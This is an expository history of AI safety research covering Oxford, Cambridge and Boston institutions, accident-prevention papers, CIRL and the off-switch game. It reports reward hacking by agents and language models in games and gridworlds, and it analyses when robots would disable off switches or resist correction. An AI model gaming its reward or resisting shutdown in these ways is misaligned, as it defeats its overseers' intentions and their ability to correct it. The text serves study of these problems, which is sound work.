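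In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled fellows of the main American AI society. Of the 80 who answered, 92.5 per cent thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. Etzioni presented this as evidence that experts did not see a threat, though someone can expect superintelligence in fifty years and still think it dangerous. The poll does show how remote the subject seemed to most senior researchers at the time. According to Sandberg, FHI's staff started publishing at AI conferences partly because practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science.

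### Cambridge and Boston

CSER grew out of a conversation in a Copenhagen taxi in 2011 between the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who was already donating to the Singularity Institute. Tallinn told Price that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price, who was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, founded the centre with Tallinn and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. Tallinn provided the first funds, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, became the founding executive director.

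CSER covered a wider range of dangers than MIRI did, including engineered diseases and ecological collapse, and drew on biologists and lawyers as well as philosophers. Its largest early contribution on AI was a second institution, the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, for which the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, awarded £10m in 2015. Price led the new centre from Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. It studied present uses of AI as well as distant ones, so its staff never fitted neatly into one camp.

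Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT, founded FLI with Tallinn, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and Viktoriya Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics. Tegmark and Bostrom had published a paper in *Nature* in 2005 on how to put an upper limit on the risk of a natural doomsday. FLI organised meetings, wrote public letters and gave out grants, but did little research itself. Tallinn funded it until Musk made a much larger donation.

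### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Tegmark and his colleagues invited a few dozen people to a meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in the first days of 2015 and kept the press out. Russell, Bostrom, Musk, the founders of DeepMind and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson came, along with many of FHI's staff. The meeting let people who had spent years criticising AI research from outside talk privately with the people doing it.

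The short, optimistic open letter that followed described steady progress in AI and large possible benefits, and called for research to make systems "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. It did not mention extinction or superintelligence. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Peter Norvig. LeCun has long dismissed the idea that AI will take over, so a signature is good evidence that someone supported this research, but not that they accepted Bostrom's argument.

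An accompanying document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark later published as an article, set out what the research should be. It opened with economics and law: how automation would affect jobs and inequality, who should be liable when a self-driving car crashes, and whether international law could cope with autonomous weapons. It then discussed four technical problems, once for systems that engineers would soon be building and again for much more capable ones.

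| Problem | Systems of the near future | Much more capable systems |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the system meet its specification? | Prove that a vehicle's controller obeys its safety rules | Prove the same of a system that rewrites itself |
| Validity: is the specification what people want? | Stop a cleaning robot from dumping dirt so that it can collect it again | Choose safe goals for a system that can act almost anywhere |
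| Security: can anyone tamper with it? | Protect learning systems from manipulation | Contain a system whose behaviour may be dangerous |
| Control: can people correct it? | Let a human take over at the right moment | Build a system that does not resist shutdown |

This arrangement let specialists in software verification contribute without having an opinion about superintelligence, and it presented the long-term problems as harder versions of ones engineers already recognised. This was diplomatic, and also had a real argument behind it, since the cleaning robot and the paperclip maker fail for the same reason. But it left open whether solving the easier problems would help much with the harder ones.

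Within days Musk gave FLI $10m. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July FLI announced 37 grants worth about $7m, of which Open Philanthropy supplied a little over $1m. The largest grant, $1.5m, was for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy under Bostrom. Sandberg puts the total for FHI's researchers at $1.8m, about a quarter of the money. MIRI received $250,000. Much of the rest went to university scientists. Russell received a grant for work on machines that learn what people want by watching them, and Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon received one for work on systems that explain their decisions. Other grants covered AI's economic effects and human control of weapons. FLI spent part of the money left over on a smaller round in 2018. Many recipients had never posted on *LessWrong*, and the grants gave them a reason to describe their work as safety research.

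### From "friendly" to "safe" and "aligned"

The names for this work changed over the same period. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" in the title of his 2001 book, and for a decade it was the usual name among his readers. To other people, it sounded like a description of an AI's personality. In 2011 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presented a paper calling for "AI safety engineering", which he contrasted with attempts to teach machines ethics. Bostrom used the term "control problem" in his book.

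"Alignment" came into use as a technical term at the end of 2014. In November Russell wrote that the field should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and in December MIRI called its research agenda *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In May 2016 Yudkowsky gave a lecture on "AI alignment". A month later researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which made "AI safety" an ordinary phrase in machine learning. These early uses may not be the first, since people had long spoken of safe machines and aligned interests.

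"Safety" was a useful name because engineers already respected the word. It also covered much more than Yudkowsky had meant, so people who agreed on very little could use it for their own work. "Alignment" was closer to his original question of how to give a machine the right aims.

### The closure of the Oxford institute

FHI grew quickly after *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. The 2018 grant was then the largest donation Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff. But the faculty controlled its appointments and stopped it from hiring or raising funds from 2020, so much of the 2018 grant went unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

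Sandberg blames FHI's closure on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator calculated that it took 308 emails to get a single small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages. In a much shorter account, the university told the press that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. It added that FHI had made an important contribution and that others at Oxford would probably continue the work.

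Some press coverage linked the closure to a racist email that Bostrom sent in 1996 and apologised for in January 2023. Neither Sandberg nor the university gave the email as a reason, and it cannot explain a hiring freeze that began in 2020, though it may have made the institute harder to defend afterwards.

Many of the staff left before FHI closed. The governance team, by then FHI's largest, became an independent organisation in 2021. Armstrong co-founded a company, Aligned AI, and Owain Evans, who had worked on teaching machines human preferences, started a research group in Berkeley. After the closure, Bostrom set up his own Macrostrategy Research Initiative and Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote FHI's best-known book on extinction, *The Precipice*, stayed in Oxford and joined an AI governance group at the school James Martin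 had funded.

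## Accident prevention in machine learning, 1994 to 2025

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) called for research on safe AI, warning that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe. They had modest agents in mind, such as a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, or a program that deletes irreplaceable files when ordered to free some disk space. Both follow their orders and cause damage that nobody thought to forbid. This concern came from ordinary engineering and predated the Singularity Institute by six years. In a 2016 poll, Oren Etzioni found that most senior AI researchers thought superintelligence was remote.

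### From planning to learning

Weld and Etzioni worked on planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They proposed giving the planner a list of conditions that its actions must not disturb. One condition might be that every file either exists on the disk or has a copy on tape. If the planner is told to free disk space and considers deleting a file with no tape copy, it finds that this would violate the condition. It can then copy the file to tape first or look for another way to free space. If there is no other way, it refuses the order. A weaker kind of condition requires the planner to tidy up before it finishes, for example by recompressing files it had to open. A human order overrides this weaker kind.

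The stricter rule forbids only new violations. If a private file is already open to everyone when the agent starts, the agent does not have to protect it. Such rules can therefore never conflict, since an agent that does nothing obeys them all. But somebody has to write down every condition, and the method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni admitted that these assumptions were unrealistic and left relaxing them to later work.

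Reinforcement learning makes accidents harder to prevent because the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a numerical reward, so it may discover that an action is disastrous only by taking it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) reviewed a sizable literature on how to avoid this. Some methods train the agent to avoid the worst outcomes as well as to do well on average. Others start its training with human demonstrations, or let it make its mistakes in a simulator. A robot helicopter can also experiment freely while it is high enough for a trusted controller to pull it out of a dive.

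In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), IBM researcher Kush Varshney started from the safety of power plants and highways. He defined safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful events, using "risk" for the expected harm when the odds are known and "uncertainty" for cases where they are unknown. Only severe outcomes count as harm, so the definition covers a bad medical diagnosis but not a badly chosen news story on a web page.

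The usual way to train a model ignores half of this definition, because it minimises the average error over a set of examples. Suppose one patient in a thousand has an unusual combination of symptoms. A model that is wrong about all of these patients and right about everyone else is still 99.9 per cent accurate. If the training data contain no such patients, the average error will not include these mistakes at all.

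Varshney matched four strategies from engineering to machine learning:

- Remove the hazard from the design, as airship builders did when they gave up hydrogen. For a model, this means using only features that cause the outcome, in a form people can interpret.
- Keep a safety margin, by limiting the worst error instead of the average one.
- Fail safely, by having the model decline to predict and pass the case to a person.
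- Add safeguards around the system, such as audits and open data.

Models usually decline to predict when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. But where there are no training examples, the position of that boundary is little more than a guess, so Varshney wanted people to examine every case with a rare combination of features.

He also treated fairness as a kind of safety margin, a limit on how much more harm a model may do to a protected group than to everyone else. A follow-up, *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), applied the same definition to machines that act in the physical world and to software that supports decisions. Under this definition, research on biased loan decisions counts as safety research, regardless of one's views on superintelligence.

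### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei and colleagues wrote only about accidents, and listed privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse as related problems. They defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful results that the designer did not expect. The mistake can lie in the goal, in how often people can check the system against the goal, or in the way the system learns. Their five problems cover all three, and they illustrate each problem with an office-cleaning robot.

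**Negative side effects.** A robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across a room. Its designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but cannot list everything else the robot should leave alone. A more general remedy is to penalise any change to the surroundings. However, if the penalty compares the room with its original state, the robot can avoid penalties by stopping people from changing things too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not a safe baseline when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

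Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings. Empowerment, an existing measure of influence, is the amount of information the robot's actions can carry into its future state. A button that cuts power to a million homes has only two settings, so it counts as one bit. Penalising empowerment could also give the robot a reason to smash the vase now, because doing so would remove the option of smashing it later.

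**Reward hacking.** A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera. If a designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using bleach, the robot can pour it down the drain. The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. Amodei and colleagues suggested, among other defences, deliberately planting a weakness in the system and stopping the agent if it exploits that weakness. They warned that a capable agent might recognise the trap and cheat elsewhere.

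**Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Its owners could tell it whether each object mattered, but they don't have time to inspect every bin. The proposed experiment gives an agent its true reward in only a tenth of its attempts and tests whether it can learn nearly as well as it would with the reward every time. The agent would have to find signs of success that are easier to observe and learn when to trust them.

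**Safe exploration.** A cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers can guard against the few disasters they foresee, for example by programming a helicopter to climb when it gets too close to the ground. For a system that runs a power grid, the list of possible disasters would be much longer, and nobody could be sure it was complete.

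**Distributional shift** is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained and those in which it is used. A robot that learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals may try to wash somebody's pet when it starts work in an office. A model in an unfamiliar situation often makes more mistakes without becoming less confident. One partial remedy is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. If a type of input is a hundred times as common in use as it was in training, each example of it counts a hundred times. This works only if the right answer for a given input has stayed the same, and it cannot help with inputs that never appeared in training.

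Amodei and colleagues thought all of these mistakes had general causes, so designers might be able to find solutions that carry over between tasks instead of correcting each mistake separately. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

Their definition judges accidents by what the designer wanted, so it leaves out harm from a system that works as intended. It also barely addresses companies that rush products into use before testing them. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), Raji and Dobbe matched each of three original problems to a real case and looked for aspects that the original framework did not cover.

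### The boat and the box

Six months later, in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Amodei and Jack Clark described a real example of reward hacking. They had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

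The targets were a poor substitute for winning because the boat could collect the same points repeatedly. DeepMind (2020) explained that extra rewards along the way can change which strategy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. In the simplest version, the designer gives every position on the course a value, and the boat earns the difference in value whenever it moves. The gains and losses then add up to zero whenever the boat circles back to its starting point.

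*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) presents a set of small puzzles designed to make failures like the boat's easy to measure. The puzzles take place on grids of at most ten squares by ten. Each has a visible reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers wanted. In one puzzle, a box blocks the direct route to the goal. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. If it pushes the box down, the box ends up in a corner and nobody can move it back. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the side, where it can still be moved. The hidden score subtracts ten points for a box in a corner.

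Suppose the direct route takes five steps and the careful one seven.

| Route | Visible reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, box stuck in the corner | 45 | 35 |
| Careful, box still movable | 43 | 43 |

An agent that maximises its reward will take the direct route, and better training will make it do so more reliably. The two learning programs that Leike and colleagues tested did well on visible reward and badly on the hidden score. They conceded that judging an agent by a score it never receives may seem unfair, but argued that designers often leave something out of their instructions in real life, and that an agent could have a general tendency to avoid actions it cannot undo.

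*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests newer agents on several of the puzzles that earlier programs failed. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the puzzles. In the box puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 41.2 points of visible reward and 34.8 on the hidden score. The largest penalty for leaving the box in a bad position is ten points, so the model must have done this in at least 64 per cent of its attempts. In a puzzle based on the boat race, it repeatedly stepped on and off one square to collect the same reward.

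These models had no description of the task, so some of their failures may be misunderstandings. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3, to complete laps in the boat puzzle, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. A version that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without being told. The reasoning model also did well in a puzzle about shutdown, but because it mistook the square that switches it off for an object to collect, walked onto it, and concluded that it had picked the object up. Further training on the visible reward did not help the smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained, and it widened the gap between their visible and hidden scores. All these models were small or about a year old, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest systems.

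### Written for sceptics

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* brought together people from both lineages. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Paul Christiano, had developed a result from MIRI's first research workshop and was writing a blog about how to control advanced AI, which is listed in the paper as one of its inspirations. He also held a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute. The acknowledgements list Holden Karnofsky, Toby Ord, Daniel Dewey and MIRI's Jessica Taylor alongside well-known machine learning researchers such as Ian Goodfellow and Jeff Dean. So some of the people behind the paper took the danger of superintelligence seriously, though the paper does not record what each author believed.

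"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" argues that extreme scenarios are unnecessary to the case for safety research and could make the discussion speculative. It cites Ernest Davis, who had reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sceptically. Amodei and colleagues described MIRI's research as more philosophical than their own and said it had not focused much on modern machine learning. For each of its five problems, the paper proposes experiments that a graduate student could run. Researchers who disagreed with Bostrom could still value this work, for example because they wanted a speech recogniser that detects when it is likely to be wrong.

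*Concrete Problems* did much more than the agenda attached to the 2015 open letter to turn long-term concerns into experiments. Several of its problems have direct precursors in the older lineage. The robot that interferes with its own reward is a practical version of a problem that theorists called "wireheading", and the vase problem resembles those in Stuart Armstrong's earlier work on low-impact agents. Leike and colleagues were more open about their purpose. They chose their puzzles with "very powerful artificial agents" in mind, although a puzzle might have only a few dozen squares.

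A researcher's topic is poor evidence of which risks worry her. Someone who studies distributional shift may be worried about human extinction or about a camera that fails in fog.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) was a successor to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of the earlier paper's six authors, wrote it with Dan Hendrycks and Nicholas Carlini. It grouped research under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) identifies monitoring and systemic effects as the main ways the scope widened. Monitoring includes detecting malfunctions and hidden functions that someone has planted in a model. Systemic safety concerns the world around the model, for example whether AI can help defenders protect computer networks. The 2021 paper gave much more weight to attackers than the 2016 paper,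 which had set security and abuse aside. It also discussed catastrophic risks more openly, while keeping the format of a research agenda for ordinary machine learning laboratories.

### *AI Safety for Everyone*

By the 2020s many people associated "AI safety" mainly with extinction. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argued that this view misdescribed the research. On 1 November 2023 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning in its title, abstract or keywords, along with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It also needed a term connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "data" or "model". They later examined the wider tension between safety and ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026).

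The search found 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*, *Unsolved Problems* and the article that grew out of the 2015 agenda. They then read the papers and removed those that were not mainly about AI, did not give the need for safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow field. This left 383, about one in seven.

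The largest of the eight groups of papers dealt with noise and outliers (mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data). Others covered models whose workings people cannot inspect, badly specified systems, unsafe exploration and deliberate attacks. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", contained research on agents that resist correction and the few papers directly about existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, added that roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested a practical remedy. The two researchers concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of safety practices in aviation, medicine and other industries, and that existential risk is only one part of it.

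Much of this breadth comes from the search terms. In statistics, a "robust" method is one that copes with outliers, so a search for the word will find many papers about outliers. The 383 papers include methods for classifying noisy data that have no obvious connection to accidents. They also include work on "safe" semi-supervised learning, a technique for using unlabelled data, where "safe" usually means that the extra data will not make the model less accurate. A paper could be included even if its authors never used the phrase "AI safety" or thought of themselves as working on it.

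The choice of databases biased the result in the same direction. Much of the research on advanced AI appeared as preprints, company reports or posts on *LessWrong* and the Alignment Forum, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left most of this out. Their count therefore cannot show what share of all AI safety research concerns extinction, or what most self-described safety researchers do.

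The search terms don't fully explain the results, though. The two researchers rejected most of the papers they found, and their requirement of a safety motivation should have removed many accidental matches. Their rule against papers on a single application probably worked against their conclusion, since it would exclude studies of one train controller or medical device, which traditional safety engineers often produce. Rerunning the search without "robust" would show how much the largest group depends on that word, but they report no such test.

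Even a perfect count would not establish a separate lineage. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that research on noisy data resembles reliability engineering and that research on constrained agents resembles control theory, but showing descent would require evidence about whom these researchers cited and who taught them. The early papers are better evidence. Weld and Etzioni drew on planning research and asked how their work related to software safety, and Varshney took his definition and strategies from safety engineers. They belonged to different parts of computer science, and *Concrete Problems* mentions Weld and Etzioni only briefly, as an earlier call for work on safety. "Accident prevention" is therefore a convenient name for several research traditions that *Concrete Problems* helped bring together.

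Kasirzadeh's policy argument depends less on the count. She wants incident reports, tests against attack and independent audits, as in industries that became safer by learning from their failures. Critics object that methods for today's systems may not work on a superintelligence. She replies that early aircraft inspections also developed into strict rules over decades. The comparison holds as long as failures are visible and small enough for people to correct afterwards. Bostrom's treacherous turn describes a system whose failures would meet neither condition, and the 383 papers cannot show whether anyone will build one.

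The review also shows how easily the two lineages get mixed up. It lists *The First Law of Robotics*, which describes a planner that copies files to tape before deleting them, among philosophical works on the risks of artificial general intelligence.

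## University groups and human-compatible AI since 2014

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Its first edition, published in 1995, ended with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" that reached no firm conclusion. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019) that by 2010 many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but few of them were mainstream AI researchers. By 2013 he thought the issue was possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried out his argument on a mostly retired audience at an art gallery in south London, comparing the arrival of superintelligence to a message from aliens who expect to land in thirty to fifty years.

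Russell had no roots in the rationalist community, but he soon joined the institutions already working on AI risk. In 2014 he wrote a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek that named CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), MIRI and FLI. By May of that year he sat on CSER's advisory board, according to the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014). When he published an essay on the risks of AI later that year, FHI told its readers that he was describing its own position. He also drafted FLI's open letter of January 2015 and signed it first, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015).

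### The fixed objective

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, traced the danger to a general feature of optimisation. If an objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a self-driving taxi rewarded only for arriving early would make its passengers as sick as necessary to save one second, because its objective doesn't include their comfort.

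In another essay, for the website Edge, Russell complained that AI researchers treated the objective as somebody else's responsibility. They had accepted in the 1980s that a machine would be uncertain about the state of the world, yet kept building machines that were certain about their goals. Russell traces his alternative to a journey on the Paris Metro, which *AI and Uncertainty* dates to the winter of 2014. He told de Quetteville in *Will AI rule the world?* that he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* when it struck him that AI ought to improve the quality of human experience but does not know what that quality is.

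Russell later reduced the programme to three principles. A machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as its main evidence about them. He expected difficulties, since people are inconsistent and weak-willed, and small errors about their values might do more damage as machines become more capable. But people have left an enormous record of what they do and how they judge one another, and a company that sells household robots has commercial reasons to get human preferences right.

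The third principle matters because a machine that is uncertain about its objective, but can never learn more about it, will behave exactly as if it were certain of the average. If it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to its owner, it will treat the action as worth +1 and go ahead.

### Learning what people want

In 1998 Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and searches for the reward that would explain it. He therefore had a method for learning objectives about fifteen years before he began to worry about superintelligence.

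*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses a limit of passive observation that arises when the same action suits two goals. Suppose people who want tea always start by filling the kettle, while people who want coffee are equally likely to start with the kettle or the grinder. If both drinks are equally popular, a robot that sees someone fill the kettle should put the chance of tea at two in three. The robot cannot be certain from this one action, even if the person chooses perfectly.

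Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two further flaws in having a robot infer its owner's reward and adopt it as its own. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee could end up wanting coffee for itself. They fixed this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that the standard method assumes the human acts as efficiently as possible, as though nobody were watching. A good teacher does things that would otherwise waste time, such as showing the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

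Their alternative is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what determines it. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behaviour separately.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that assumes she is maximizing the value of her own two items concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1. If it started by treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average estimate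 is now 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

Finding the best pair of strategies is difficult in larger games. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player game can be reduced to a problem with a single decision-maker, which makes the calculation exponentially easier, though it can still be very hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents a faster method and tests it on a kitchen task, where the human sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would mislead the robot about the recipe. The method's developers acknowledged that they were still far from solving the problem in the real world.

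### The off-switch game

The programme's best-known result concerns shutdown. Omohundro had argued that an AI with almost any goal would resist being turned off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

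Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a human who knows the true value, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. This is 4 more than acting at once, which equals the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, in general, deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

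However, people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, she allows the good action with probability 1 − *p* and the bad one with probability *p*. Deferring is then worth 5(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 5 − 9*p*, which is more than 1 only when *p* is below 4/9. At *p* = 1/2 her decision carries no information, so the robot should ignore it.

The robot's tolerance for human error falls quickly as it becomes more confident.

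| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A robot should sometimes ignore the human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also used a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme, covers any pattern of beliefs and errors and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

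Designers cannot solve the problem by making every robot extremely uncertain, because a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants makes worse choices and is less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose between.

The game also leaves out other ways for the robot to learn. If the robot could disable the switch, investigate the action on its own and discover the true value, it would expect to earn 5, as much as by deferring to a perfect human and more than by deferring to one who sometimes makes mistakes. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to seek information, but it has a reason to defer to humans only while they are its best source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. Writers around MIRI use the name "fully updated deference" for a related difficulty, which is that a machine that has learned all it can about human preferences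 gains nothing more by deferring.

Another simplification is that the human knows everything she needs to judge the action. A robot may have good evidence that its action is worth +10, but she cannot see that evidence and would stop the robot. Deferring is then worth 0, so the robot acts. She cannot tell this robot from one that has made a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adapts the model to players with incomplete information.

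### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017) raised a more damaging objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which MIRI supported. The proof assumes that the robot is uncertain in the right way. Suppose a programmer makes a sign error, so that the robot thinks an action is worth either +10 or +8 when the second value should be −8. The robot is still uncertain, but it now values acting at 9. It expects that a perfect human would never stop it, so deferring to her is worth 9 at best, and less if she might make a mistake. The robot therefore acts, and half the time the result is −8. If she tries to stop it, it will conclude that she has made an error.

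In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50. There is a one-in-ten chance that the robot's designers have made a sign error that turns the −50 into +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, so a shutdown button does not help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The error and the bad case coincide 5 per cent of the time, which takes 2.5 off the average outcome. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, people lose on average whatever they do.

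If engineers force the robot to obey the button, people can gain 0.9 on average by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys. But a faulty robot will avoid the button if it can, and rewarding robots for shutting down makes a working robot shut down too. Carey also tried a simple version of Stuart Armstrong's proposal to make the robot indifferent to shutdown. This version failed whenever the robot could gain anything by avoiding the button, for example by reusing the button's parts.

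A robot could instead obey people for a trial period and check whether its model predicts their orders. Carey imagines a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one because its software gives both the same label. It predicts the orders perfectly, so it passes the check and then performs the bad action forever.

One reply is that the robot should also doubt its own programming. Russell had suggested giving machines very broad initial beliefs about human values and making them averse to risk. This helps in the small example, because a robot that sees a one-in-ten chance that the supposed +8 is really −8 will again defer to anyone who errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. Carey answers that no machine can reason about every possible world and every possible set of values, so designers will have to use approximations, which may leave out the mistake the designers have made.

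Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct, and had left the effects of a wrong model to future work. Carey's objection does not refute their theorem, but it greatly reduces its value as a safety guarantee, because people most want an off switch when other parts of the design have failed. He recommended a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, in a system with no incentive to remove it. He thought it feasible to describe such a system within the cooperative framework. Andrew Critch of the Berkeley centre and David Krueger, then in Montreal, accepted Carey's point in their research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which cites him for the warning that a machine may still resist correction if its designers specify its uncertainty badly.

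Language models fit this theory only loosely. Companies commonly train them by first fitting a reward function to human raters' choices between answers. The usual formula for a rater's choice is the same S-shaped curve that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for their error-prone human, so this step closely resembles inverse reinforcement learning. But the company then typically trains the model to maximise that reward function, and Russell's warning about fixed objectives applies to this second step. The off-switch theorem cannot predict whether such a model will accept shutdown, because nobody has given the model an explicit set of beliefs about what people want.

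The theory is more useful for deciding when a software agent should ask permission. In the example with even odds, asking a perfect judge is worthwhile if the interruption reduces the payoff by less than 4. If the agent is 99 per cent confident that its action is good, that limit falls to 0.08, even though a bad action would do as much harm as before.

### The Berkeley centre and other university groups

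Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in August 2016, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Open Philanthropy (2016) gave it $5,555,550 over five years, and understood that Russell would not have announced such a centre without substantial new money. He also had smaller sums from FLI, the Leverhulme Trust and DARPA, the American military's research agency. His co-investigators came from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan and included the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists a renewal of almost $12m for another five years. CHAI is still active, though the newest progress report on its website covers the year to May 2023.

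By the money test, CHAI belongs firmly to the safety camp. Its technical ideas, however, came mostly from machine learning, robotics and economics.

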